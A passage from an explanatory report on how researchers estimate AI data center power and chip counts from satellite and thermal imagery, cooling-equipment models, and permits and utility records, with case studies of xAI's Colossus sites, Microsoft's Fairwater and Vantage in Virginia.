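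The first date was open to doubt even without images, because most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Counting from the announcement, that would put the opening between April 2026 and April 2027, a range that includes the new date. The new date also weakens the idea that Khazna was trying to look ahead of schedule, because the company admitted to a long delay in the same month that it made the claim about steel.

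### Delays at many sites

Commercial firms now repeat the Ajman comparison at hundreds of sites. SynMax's *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* describes weekly monitoring of more than 680 locations by satellite and thermal drone. In April 2026, the Financial Times used the firm's data to report that about 40% of American projects due that year risked delay. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, projects involving Microsoft and OpenAI were among those expected to run more than three months late, which the companies denied.

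SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing database, gives a less alarming account. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reported that the firm had changed its forecast by only about 1% in six months. The forecast covers the capacity that the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026. They were mainly disputing a different and more dramatic claim, that half of the year's capacity would be late or canceled, which they blamed on forecasters who take announcements at face value.

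The two firms' findings may both be right. SynMax compares progress with announced deadlines, whereas SemiAnalysis compares its new forecast with its old one. The old forecast already discounted deadlines that looked unrealistic. Counting sites also gives a small project from an inexperienced builder the same weight as a huge one from Google. Both firms sell their data, so outsiders can't check most of the images behind either figure.

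### Thermal and drone images: is the site running?

A finished building looks much the same from above whether its chips are busy or have not arrived. Cars in the parking lot show only that staff are there. Thermal sensors can give better evidence of whether the chips are running, because the cooling equipment outside warms up when they are.

Both satellite and aerial images are available of a campus in Vineland, New Jersey, that belongs to Nebius, a cloud company. In March 2025, the plan was to have 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. In September, an executive leading the project said that the full 50 MW building was about to be delivered. But Knuhtsen and colleagues examined satellite images showing that workers were then installing rooftop chillers for only half of that capacity. On December 15, workers were still installing the chillers for the other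 half. Based on the chillers, SemiAnalysis judged that the first 25 MW had been delivered in about October, and it estimated that the other 25 MW followed in January or February 2026.

SynMax (2026) flew a thermal drone over the campus on March 9 and found cooling units that were in place but cold, a sign that the building was not running. This is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's account. The two firms may have been describing different buildings, since Nebius plans six 50 MW units in Vineland. The builder may also have handed over the halls, as SemiAnalysis said, before the chips inside were in use. Installed chillers show that a building is nearly ready, but they have to be warm to show that something inside is working. A single flight captures only one moment, so repeated flights would be stronger evidence.

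Satellites can also take thermal images, though these are much less sharp. SatVu, a British company, released one in which warm and cold areas among the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards show which parts of a site are active. SatVu described the site as a major American data center. Payload identified it more precisely as a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas, and reported that the image came from HotSat-1, a satellite whose camera has since failed. The image also illustrates the method's main weakness, since heat shows that computers are working but not whether they are training an AI model or mining bitcoin.

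SatVu launched a replacement, HotSat-2, on March 30, 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. That is too coarse to count the fans on a chiller, so analysts would still need sharp daylight images. The sensor works day and night, and DataCentreNews UK reported that a future group of SatVu satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. Repeated images could show when a new hall first warms up, perhaps before its owner announces the opening.

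Wasil and colleagues, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), considered infrared imaging particularly promising for finding secret data centers because AI chips give off so much heat. But finding an unknown site is much harder than checking a known one, since steelworks, cement plants and cryptocurrency mines are hot too.

Drones and aircraft fly low enough to capture details of a few centimeters, and can photograph a building from the side. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to identify cooling and power equipment and to work out when a site started operating. Photographs taken from an airplane showed more gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis than the company had permits for. But drones and aircraft need access to the airspace, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, and a government that wants to hide a site can refuse it.

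### Automated detection

A program that could recognize data centers would let researchers search whole countries without relying on press reports. Joshua Clymer wrote one in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every site above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW.

That is encouraging for large sites, but a searcher also needs to know how often a program flags buildings that are not data centers. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000 buildings, a search of a million buildings would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, so the false alarms could easily outnumber the real finds, and someone would have to check every flagged building by hand.

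SemiAnalysis has trained a vision model on hundreds of thousands of satellite images and uses it to estimate how much capacity is under construction. The model is proprietary, so outsiders can't measure its accuracy. The Federation of American Scientists calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present", which is fair for reliably searching a whole country but understates what these programs can already do with large sites.

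Automation is easier when the location is known. *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* (Janosov, 2026) used Sentinel-2 images to calculate a vegetation index, which is high where plants are growing and falls when builders clear the land. Nineteen of the sites showed a clear break in the index between 2020 and 2025 that marked the start of construction, and 14 showed a substantial loss of vegetation within the site's footprint. The signal was clearest at sites that had been forest, but there were only three of these. A site on bare ground or an old parking lot would show little change.

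### Heim and Pilz's objection

AI computing researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because the number of chips, their type and their power use are all hard to determine from an image. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images can't show what is indoors, but replies that outsiders can use them to verify visible equipment and construction progress without relying on the company, and to roughly estimate a site's capacity.

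Heim and Pilz are right that chip types are hard to identify from images. A hall full of Google TPUs can look the same as one full of Nvidia GPUs, and a wrong guess can change the result a lot, as the 41% cut at Lake Mariner showed. The number of chips is nearly as hard to determine, because any estimate of it from power depends on the chip type.

Ordinary satellite and aerial images show equipment that limits how much electricity a data center could use, though not how much it is using today. The Federation's study of Colossus estimated this limit from substations. The Memphis utility had published an annotated satellite image of two substations, one supplying 8 MW and a planned one of 150 MW. A later image shows a third substation about as large as the second, so the study estimated that it could supply roughly another 150 MW, for a total of about 308 MW. The utility's own figure for the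 site was 300 MW. This is a weak test of the method, because the utility had announced the third substation and the extra 150 MW before the study made its estimate. Still, an analyst can get a rough limit this way from equipment of known size, and can get another by counting the fans on cooling units.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. An analyst can learn a lot from images about whether Khazna is on schedule. Working out where the world's AI chips have gone requires knowing what is inside each building and finding unannounced sites.

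In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart accept that cooling equipment might distinguish AI data centers from ordinary ones, but they expect that a government could hide the difference fairly easily.

Some data centers are hard to assess from images even though nobody is trying to hide them. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI estimates that one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's model for estimating power from cooling equipment doesn't cover these buildings. Analysts can still look for other equipment, such as the backup generators visible at the Madison County site, but cooling equipment is the most useful clue to power. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space. Water-cooled chillers are also hard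 to see because operators usually keep them indoors. Smaller data centers often occupy ordinary commercial buildings and may show none of the usual features.

### Restrictions on images in 2026

Researchers also depend on companies that may delay or restrict access to their images. In March 2026, during the U.S.-Israeli war with Iran, Planet Labs began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf States, Iraq, Kuwait and nearby conflict zones by four days. On March 11 it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Vantor also restricted its images of the region. Both companies said no government had ordered the restrictions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

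Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that by April the U.S. government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold images of the conflict region indefinitely, and that Planet Labs had agreed. Planet Labs restored its Middle East imagery about three months later, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026).

The March restrictions applied to new images, so a researcher could still have repeated the Ajman study with pictures from 2024 and 2025. Checking whether Khazna was on track to meet its December 2026 deadline would have been harder, because the restrictions covered Gulf States including the Emirates.

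## From cooling equipment to power and chips

Researchers can estimate a data center's power from its cooling equipment because nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, which the equipment must remove as fast as the chips produce it. A data center that runs 200 MW of computers therefore needs equipment that can remove at least 200 MW of heat. Epoch AI points out that the massive chillers used for this are hard to hide.

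### Epoch AI's cooling model

To estimate cooling capacity in megawatts, Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a regression, a statistical formula that predicts one quantity from others. The regression uses a unit's type, number of fans, fan diameter and floor space to predict how much heat the unit can remove. Different types of equipment need different formulas. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air over coils of hot refrigerant, and Epoch AI estimates its capacity from the number of fans. A cooling tower evaporates some of its water, which removes much more heat per fan.

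The next step is to get from cooling capacity to IT power:

**IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the computers, such as power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI reasons that a site's cooling capacity lies between its IT power and its total facility power, so the overhead is more than 1 but less than the peak PUE.

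One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, is a good example because a permit gives a figure to compare with. An overhead image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these, the model calculates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. The permit gives the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. Engineers usually allow 3 gallons a minute for each "cooling tower ton", a unit equal to 4,396 watts of heat:

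144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%, which is close for an estimate from a photograph. But the permit gives a flow of water, and the standard conversion to heat assumes that the water cools by about 10°F in the tower. If the water in Omaha cools by 12°F, the same flow carries away 20% more heat.

The permit also lets us check only the first step, estimating cooling capacity from the fans. Assuming the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI usually uses for Google, the building's IT power could be from 175 to 210 MW, depending on the cooling overhead. If some of the towers are spares, the true figure would be lower.

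### How accurate the model is

Product specifications suggest that the real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. The same unit removes more heat when its fans run faster, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that satellite images don't show fan speed.

Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained a true cooling capacity, its estimates were near-perfect. Where it had some other reference value, such as an estimate of IT power from the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that value. Epoch AI's further analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates will be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value. For a site estimated at 100 MW, the true figure would then be between about 71 and 140 MW about 80% of the time.

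Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data, so these results are not a fully independent test. Before the tuning, an earlier Epoch AI page reported differences of up to a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 1.3 for the 77% result. Some of that improvement may not carry over to new sites. Many of the reference values are themselves estimates, so a close match could mean that both figures are wrong in the same direction. For a site not used to build the model, the factor of 1.4 is a safer guide than the 77–118% range.

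Estimates based on cooling equipment can span a wide range, even for a single site. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch AI used this method to estimate roughly 200–500 MW for Colossus 1, xAI's first data center in Memphis. The published figure of 300 MW falls within that range, but so would 450 MW. The published figure is also only a rough check, because it is the power xAI requested from the grid, and the site has gas turbines as well.

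Colossus 1 was hard to measure partly because xAI replaced its cooling equipment while the site was running. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that by September 2025, workers had removed some of the air-cooled chillers and were adding large cooling towers. Epoch AI cut its estimate of IT power from 340 to 268 MW, then restored it in November. By February 2026, all the chillers were disconnected or removed. An analyst who counted all the equipment visible during the changeover could have counted some cooling capacity twice.

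The estimate of 340 MW is reasonably consistent with later figures. In May 2026 Anthropic, which was taking over all of the site's computing capacity, said that this capacity was more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips. But the match is weak evidence for the cooling model, because Epoch AI could also work out the power from the chip counts that Elon Musk, xAI's founder, had disclosed.

### Fairwater: the wrong kind of fan

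Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error than any uncertainty about fan speed. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, and the wrong formula gave an estimate of 1.5 GW. Both can look like arrays of large fans from above, but the condensers don't use evaporating water, so each fan removes much less heat.

In April 2026, after the first phase of Fairwater Wisconsin opened, Epoch AI put the site's capacity at about 450,000 H100e. If its chips use about as much power per H100e as the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2, that is roughly 400 MW of IT power, and the first estimate was almost four times too high.

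Comparing the figure with the building's size is enough to reveal a fourfold error, but an estimate 50% too high might have looked reasonable.

### From power to chips

Researchers calculate the number of chips by dividing a site's IT power by the IT power per chip, which depends on the type of chip. Companies occasionally disclose the type, but in most cases Epoch AI infers it from the chips the site's owner was buying and the date the site opened, assuming that chips go into service one quarter after their sale. For a Microsoft data center that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia B200s. For a Google site that opened in the first quarter of 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of TPU, the v6e and the v7.

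The estimate depends heavily on this guess. The table shows what 100 MW of IT power could support with three different chips. The power per chip comes from Epoch AI's record of Colossus 1, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, and the Lake Mariner figures.

| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips in 100 MW | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.39 kW | 72,000 | 72,000 H100e |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.17 kW | 46,000 | 116,000 H100e |
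| Google TPU v7 | 1.67 kW | 60,000 | 140,000 H100e |

A researcher who assumed H100s in a building full of B200s would overestimate the number of chips by 57% and underestimate computing capacity by 38%. Confusing H100s with TPU v7s would change the capacity estimate by a factor of nearly two. This error multiplies with any error in the power estimate from the cooling model. If the power estimate were also off by a factor of 1.4 in the same direction, the capacity estimate would be off by a factor of 2.7.

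Few estimates are likely to be that bad, since researchers usually know the owner and seldom have to choose between Google's chips and Nvidia's. They are more likely to get the chip generation wrong. An owner may keep new chips in storage for longer than a quarter, or fill a new hall with older ones. If the owner was buying two generations at once, as Google was, Epoch AI also has to guess the proportion of each. Epoch AI has no purchases to look up for the ten sites in its database with no listed chip owner.

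IT power can also be calculated in the other direction, from a known number of chips. Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling model but can use it less often. Colossus 1 opened with about 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimated that they needed 139 MW of IT power, which implies 122 MW for the servers alone. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for investors ahead of its stock market listing, later gave "approximately 130 megawatts of compute power" for the same chips. If SpaceX meant server power, as Epoch AI believes, the estimate was only 6% too low.

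### Was Colossus 2 a gigawatt cluster?

The best-known use of the cooling method was to challenge a claim by Musk. On January 17, 2026, he posted that Colossus 2, xAI's second data center in Memphis, was operational and the world's first gigawatt training cluster. He said it would grow to 1.5 GW in April.

Epoch AI responded two days later that Colossus 2 was running but probably wouldn't reach 1 GW until May, because it didn't have enough cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) at full power, even in winter. The site had about 350 MW of cooling capacity, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), a copy of an article from Tom's Hardware.

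At 2.17 kW each, 550,000 Blackwell chips need about 1.2 GW of IT power. The estimated 350 MW of cooling is enough for about 160,000 of them. Based on product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be at most twice the estimate, which would still support little more than half of the chips.

Air-cooled equipment works better in cold weather, so a rating for hot days could understate the site's capacity in January. Epoch AI said its conclusion held "even in winter conditions", and the chips would have needed more than three times the estimated capacity.

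Another possibility is that some of the equipment was not visible. Chillers can be indoors, and temporary coolers are easy to overlook. But heat from indoor chillers still has to leave the building, and the gap was too large to explain by a few missed units. Epoch AI had counted 121 air-cooled chillers at the site in September 2025, with a combined capacity of about 200 MW, and closing the gap would have taken around 500 more like them.

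A third possibility is that Musk was counting something else, such as the power supply, chips waiting for installation, or both Memphis sites together. xAI does not appear to have answered Epoch AI directly. The Tom's Hardware article included an answer from xAI's chatbot, Grok, that the launch might be phased, but this is not a company statement.

SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, came closest to replying in its S-1/A. It still described xAI as the first company to deploy a "gigawatt-scale" training cluster, but it also stated that Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 "collectively provide approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power". It reported the same total for March 31, 2026, so ten weeks after Musk's post, the company needed both sites to reach a gigawatt. SpaceX calls this measure "nameplate compute draw" and calculates it by multiplying the number of installed chips by their power.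 The measure leaves out cooling and other overhead, and doesn't show whether the chips are running.

Even that total is hard to reconcile with the company's other figures. According to Epoch AI's dating, SpaceX had brought two groups of chips online at Colossus 2 by early April, with 210 and 220 MW of compute power. Colossus 1 adds about 300 MW, for a total of about 730 MW. The rest may have been installed chips that were not yet switched on, or chips at other sites. The measure was also higher than outside estimates in 2025. Bavto (2026), writing for the data center directory Baxtel, reported that SpaceX's chief financial officer gave 400 MW for the second quarter of that year. At that time, Epoch AI estimated 278 MW of IT power at Colossus 1, and Colossus 2 had not opened.

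### A better test of counting chillers

The filing also provides a more independent test of the cooling method than Epoch AI's reference data. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, SemiAnalysis, 2025) counted 119 air-cooled chillers at the site on August 22, 2025, and estimated their cooling capacity at about 200 MW, enough for roughly 110,000 GB200s. Months later, SpaceX disclosed that the first group had about 110,000 GB200 processors with about 210 MW of compute power.

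Earlier announcements may partly explain why the number of chips matches, but the 200 MW estimate came from counting chillers. It is close to SpaceX's 210 MW, though that figure probably covers only the servers. Other computing equipment would bring the IT power to about 239 MW, and the chiller estimate is 16% below that. xAI may have added more chillers before the chips started running in October.

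Comparing power with chip numbers also helps show whether SpaceX's "GB200 processors" were single chips or modules of two. The 110,000 processors use 210 MW, or about 1.9 kilowatts each. A rack of 72 chips would therefore use about 137 kilowatts if each processor were a single chip, but only 69 kilowatts if each were a module of two. Epoch AI describes such racks as using more than 100 kilowatts, so SpaceX almost certainly meant single chips.

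### Later estimates for Colossus 2

Epoch AI now uses SpaceX's figures to date the growth of the site:

| Date in Epoch AI's record | Chips added, according to SpaceX | Total compute power | Epoch AI's IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2025 | 110,000 GB200 | 210 MW | 239 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | 110,000 GB300 | 430 MW | 490 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | At least 220,000 GB300 | Over 830 MW | 946 MW |

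Each figure in the last column is the compute power multiplied by 1.14, Epoch AI's usual allowance for computing equipment outside the AI servers. The widely quoted 946 MW therefore comes from the company's numbers, and the cooling equipment is used to check them. This check matters most for the last row, because SpaceX described that group of chips as a future expansion. Epoch AI calculated that the cooling equipment on site in June could support about 850 MW of IT power. The 10% difference from 946 MW is well within the model's usual error. The estimate is good evidence that xAI had built most of the expansion, but it isn't precise enough to show whether the last 100 MW was there.

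In January, Epoch AI's record listed 239 MW of IT power in operation at Colossus 2, which had around 350 MW of cooling. Operators often install cooling equipment before the chips that need it, so the cooling estimate was an upper limit on the IT power in use. By these figures, Musk's figure of one gigawatt was about four times the IT power in operation at the time.

If the site's peak PUE is about 1.4, its total facility power was roughly 690 MW on April 6 and 1,320 MW on June 15. Colossus 2 therefore passed 1 GW sometime between those dates, three to five months after Musk's post. Epoch AI's January forecast of May was about right, but its November 2025 forecast of February had also been overoptimistic. Musk promised 1.5 GW for April 2026, and Epoch AI now expects the site to reach that much IT power in early 2027. It expects permanent cooling for only about 1,390 MW by then, so mobile coolers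 would have to make up the difference.

The power supply offers another check, since Colossus 2 gets no electricity from the grid. Cleanview reports that all of the site's power comes from gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Satellite images from mid-May 2026 showed an estimated 59 turbines there, with a combined capacity of about 1.3 GW. Dividing that capacity by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives about 930 MW for the computers. Epoch AI calculated about 900 MW from the turbines. Both figures are slightly below 946 MW, which suggests the site had little or no power to spare if all its chips were running at their peak.

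## Permits, utility records and local government documents

In the United States, even a company that won't answer journalists' questions can rarely build a data center without filing paperwork. It needs permission to burn fuel, clear land and discharge water, and it usually seeks a grid connection and a tax break. These documents are some of the best public evidence of what a company intends to build, and they can contain exact equipment ratings, like the cooling figures in the Omaha permit.

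### What is on file, and where

| Document | What it can show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit | Number, model and rating of generators and turbines | State or county air agency |
| Building and land-use permits | Address, number of buildings, blueprints | City or county |
| Water permits and registrations | Withdrawals and wastewater, sometimes cooling capacity | State agency or local utility |
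| Tax agreements and assessments | Planned investment, value of tax breaks | County or other local government |
| Utility and grid-operator notices | Power supplied, requested or under study | Utility or grid operator |

The records for one site are usually scattered, because no single permit covers a data center. TDEC's *Data Centers*, a guide from Tennessee's environment department, explains that the department regulates particular equipment and activities rather than whole projects. In Tennessee, a builder who disturbs an acre or more of land needs a stormwater permit. Anyone planning to take at least 10,000 gallons of water a day from a river or well must register, but a data center that buys its water from the city would not appear in that register.

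Tax records can help researchers estimate the value of data center property. & the West, a Stanford University publication, found from a tax assessor's spreadsheet that Amazon avoided $83.9 million in taxes in Morrow County, Oregon, in 2024, up from about $2 million five years earlier. Dividing the avoided tax by the tax rate gives a rough value for the exempt property. At a rate of 1.5%, chosen only for illustration, the property would be worth about $5.6 billion. The calculation can't separate AI servers from other equipment.

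### Finding the documents

Some agencies publish their permits online. The Virginia Department of Environmental Quality's *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2026) had nearly 200 entries on September 8. Counting these entries is a poor way to count AI data centers because one Amazon entry covers seven numbered facilities, Visa has four entries under one registration number, and the list includes a hospital company and the mortgage firm Freddie Mac. For documents that aren't online, researchers can file a request under the state's freedom of information law.

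Permits often list data centers under unfamiliar names. Virginia's list includes "Nova Mango Farms LLC", and Meta has used a company called Wildcat LLC, according to *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* by Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. In a Texas permit database, Cleanview found 312 pages on OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene under the name "Longhorn Data Center". A search for "OpenAI" or "Stargate" could easily have missed them, so it helps to search by address, county and type of equipment too.

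Cleanview's three researchers spent most of a summer building their first dataset. They read hundreds of permit files, then checked developers' websites, investor presentations and local news for related projects. Local reporters who attend county meetings often write about a zoning request long before the company announces anything. Epoch AI uses AI tools to search local permit databases, but still has to do some searching and reading by hand.

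### From backup generators to power

Nearly all data centers have backup diesel generators. Since these pollute the air, operators normally need a permit that lists them, and a simple multiplication gives the backup capacity:

**backup capacity = number of generators × rating of each**

Operators often buy enough backup generators to run the whole facility at its peak, so backup capacity is a clue to total facility power. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), a study of ways to power these sites, follows engineering guidance that the generators should meet full demand even with one out of service. A researcher must still divide total facility power by the peak PUE to get IT power.

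A permit that Virginia DEQ (2023) issued to Vantage Data Centers for a site in Sterling, Virginia, shows how this works. It covers 49 emergency generators of 2.75 MW each:

49 × 2.75 MW = 134.75 MW

If one generator is a spare, the other 48 can supply 132 MW. The same permit covers eight gas turbines of 16.5 MW each, which also total 132 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 132 MW would support about 94 MW of IT power. The exact match may be partly coincidence, because Vantage could have more than one spare generator, and one of the turbines could also be a spare.

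The diesel generators and turbines in this permit total 267 MW, about twice the likely demand, because each set can supply the same load. The permit also lists two "black start" generators of the same model, which don't count as backup for the computers because they are for starting the turbines.

The date of the permit matters even more. Vantage's previous permit, from April 2023, covered nine generators, or 24.75 MW. The new version, issued five months later, raised the total more than fivefold. It lists the other 40 generators as equipment "to be constructed", so researchers need a photograph or a site visit to confirm that they arrived.

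Vantage may run each diesel generator for no more than 29 hours a year for scheduled maintenance and tests, so researchers can learn little about the computers' everyday power use from the generators' operating hours. The turbine records could be more informative, because Vantage must record the turbines' load at least every 15 minutes. Any records it submits to the state come under Virginia's freedom of information law, but the company keeps these logs itself, and the state may never ask for them.

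Researchers can use permits to add up generator capacity across a whole region. For *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators* (2026), a reporter at Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB) used state permits to build a database of every generator at each data center in one region, then totaled their capacity. The reporter wanted to estimate how much the generators would pollute during a long blackout, which the permits don't cover.

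### Business Insider's national survey

To map data centers across the United States, Business Insider requested air permits for generators from all 50 states and Washington, DC. In 2025 it published a map of 1,240 data centers. According to Online Journalism Awards' *The true cost of data centers*, its reporters also used property records, utility filings, tax agreements and satellite images. The updated map in Business Insider's *See if there's a data center near you* (2026) shows 1,416 sites built or approved for construction by the end of 2025.

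Business Insider's *US Data Center Power Use Set to Jump 50%* (2026) estimates each site's electricity use from the number and type of its generators, giving a low figure, a high figure and an average. The total is 224–359 terawatt-hours a year if every permitted site opens. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average demand of 26–41 GW. The range is wide partly because electricity use depends on how heavily each site runs, which can't be determined from a generator permit.

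Several companies objected to the figures. QTS, a data center developer, said it currently uses less electricity than the estimates, which project future use. That is a good reason not to treat the total as present demand. Amazon said giving a range was misleading, but a single figure would have hidden the uncertainty.

Business Insider counted 38 Meta data centers in the United States, but Meta said it had 28 and that some of the extra sites were offices. Business Insider had included them because their permits carried industry codes for data centers. It estimated that they account for 0.2% of Meta's data center power, so the error hardly affects the power total. The survey also missed some data centers. It found permits for 56 belonging to Equinix, which rents out data center space, but Equinix said it had 79 built or under construction.

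### Why the method fails at the largest sites

The generator method is least reliable for the largest AI data centers. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, and that this is increasingly true at these sites.

Estimates based on permits for backup generators can be too low when developers build their own power plants, because some of these developers install no backup generators. Business Insider's estimates are far too low for xAI's complex in Memphis and Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana for this reason, and it calls its overall electricity estimates "certainly an undercount". More developers are now building their own plants. Floodlight's *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'* reports a count by Cleanview of nearly 60 American data centers that plan to build gas plants.

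Some operators may also accept a greater risk of outages and decide that full backup is not worth the cost, because they can restart a training run from a saved copy after a power cut. Total backup generator capacity is a reasonable estimate of peak demand for an ordinary data center, but it is often closer to a minimum for a giant AI campus, so researchers also need to look for turbine permits and grid connections there.

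### Substations at Colossus 1

The records for Colossus 1 cover both its grid connection and its turbines. The Federation of American Scientists' estimate from the substations was 8 MW higher than the total given by the utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water. The new substation was marked as 150 MW on the utility's map, but it was supplying only 142 MW, and an older one nearby supplied another 8 MW, according to a notice the utility issued in May 2025. xAI had requested a further 150 MW, which would come from a third substation.

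The utility expected to deliver the extra power in the fall of 2025. Images in Epoch AI's record show the third substation looking complete but unconnected on September 17, with construction still under way in its yard on October 19. By February 11, 2026, cables connected it to the building. Epoch AI assumed the power had arrived by November 7, based on the utility's estimate. That may be right, but the images show only that the substation was connected sometime between October and February.

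Utility records can also describe power that a customer may never receive. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* notes that in May 2025, the utility was studying options for supplying Colossus 2 with 260 MW to 1.1 GW, although xAI had not submitted a final request. Colossus 2 still had no utility power a year later.

### Turbines at Colossus 1: 35 in place, 15 in the application

xAI did not wait for the substations. According to Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline from a legal advocacy group that opposes the project, the company began installing gas turbines shortly after announcing the site in June 2024. The center asked the Shelby County Health Department for any permits on August 1, and the department found none. Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) reported the same month that the department had confirmed this.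 In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center published photographs taken from a small plane that showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's data center in Memphis. *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025) put their combined capacity at 422 MW. The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were running. The center then commissioned a flight with a thermal camera, which detected heat coming from more than 30.

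Some later accounts get the permit history wrong. The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, and Cleanview writes that the site was "originally permitted" for 15. But the county had no permits on file in August 2024, and xAI applied only in January 2025. The county issued the permit on July 2, 2025, for 15 permanent turbines, as the Tri-State Defender reported. xAI had no air permit for any of the 35 turbines when the photographs were taken that spring.

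Local officials said that an exemption let the turbines run for up to 364 days without a permit. Fortune (2025) reported that a lawyer for the center said no such exemption existed for turbines, and that more than 364 days had passed anyway. According to the NAACP, a civil rights organization that appealed the permit, the health department had relied on an exemption for "nonroad engines", a category that typically covers construction equipment.

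In December 2025, the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal without settling the question. The vote was 6–1, the Tri-State Defender reported, and the center's timeline gives the reason as mootness, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide. By then, xAI had told the television station WREG that it had decommissioned all the temporary turbines. In January 2026, the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote, in a passage quoted by the NAACP, that it had historically regulated even portable turbines as "stationary sources". The EPA's statement strongly supports the center's reading of the law, but it isn't a court ruling against xAI.

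Counting turbines does not directly measure the power that the computers use. The 35 turbines and the 150 MW from the grid had a combined capacity of 572 MW. Epoch AI estimated the site's IT power that spring at 278 MW, or about 390 MW for the whole facility assuming a peak PUE of 1.4. Some turbines were probably spares or running below full power, and the thermal images can't show how much power each one was producing.

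After xAI removed the temporary turbines, the permit overstated the site's capacity instead of understating it. The 15 permitted turbines are the same model as Vantage's in Virginia, so together they would have a capacity of about 248 MW. Cleanview counted only 12 in an image from May 2026, or 198 MW.

### A moving count in Southaven

Southern Environmental Law Center's *Musk's xAI explores another massive methane gas turbine installation* (2025) described documents showing that xAI was considering 40 to 90 turbines for Colossus 2, its second Memphis site. Two months later, an xAI affiliate called MZX Tech bought a former power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and the turbines went there. A researcher who checked only Shelby County's air permits would have missed them.

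The number of turbines in Southaven depends on the date and the source:

| Date | Turbines | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August–December 2025 | 27 | The NAACP (2026), in a lawsuit against xAI |
| March 2026 | 33 | Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* |
| After the April 2026 lawsuit | 46 | Mississippi's environmental regulator, according to Cleanview |
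| Mid-May 2026 | 59 | Cleanview's count from satellite images |

xAI was adding turbines throughout this period, so the figures don't all contradict each other. But the groups that sued believed there were 33 turbines when they filed, and the regulator later gave a figure of 46, so they had probably missed some.

In March 2026, Mississippi approved a permit for 41 turbines with about 1.2 GW of capacity, but xAI had installed none of them by mid-May. The turbines running at the site were mobile units on trailers, which the permit did not cover. Mississippi considers such units exempt from permits for up to a year, but the Southern Environmental Law Center disputes this. Adding the permitted 1.2 GW to the 1.3 GW estimated from the images would have nearly doubled the site's apparent capacity.

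When the NAACP asked a judge in May to shut the turbines down, xAI replied in a court filing that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. The statement is evidence that the turbines were the site's main power supply, although xAI had a reason to stress its need for them.

### Plans, local rules and secrecy

Epoch AI considers permits among the most reliable sources about a company's plans, but plans change. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. A permit can remain in a public database long after the company has changed the design.

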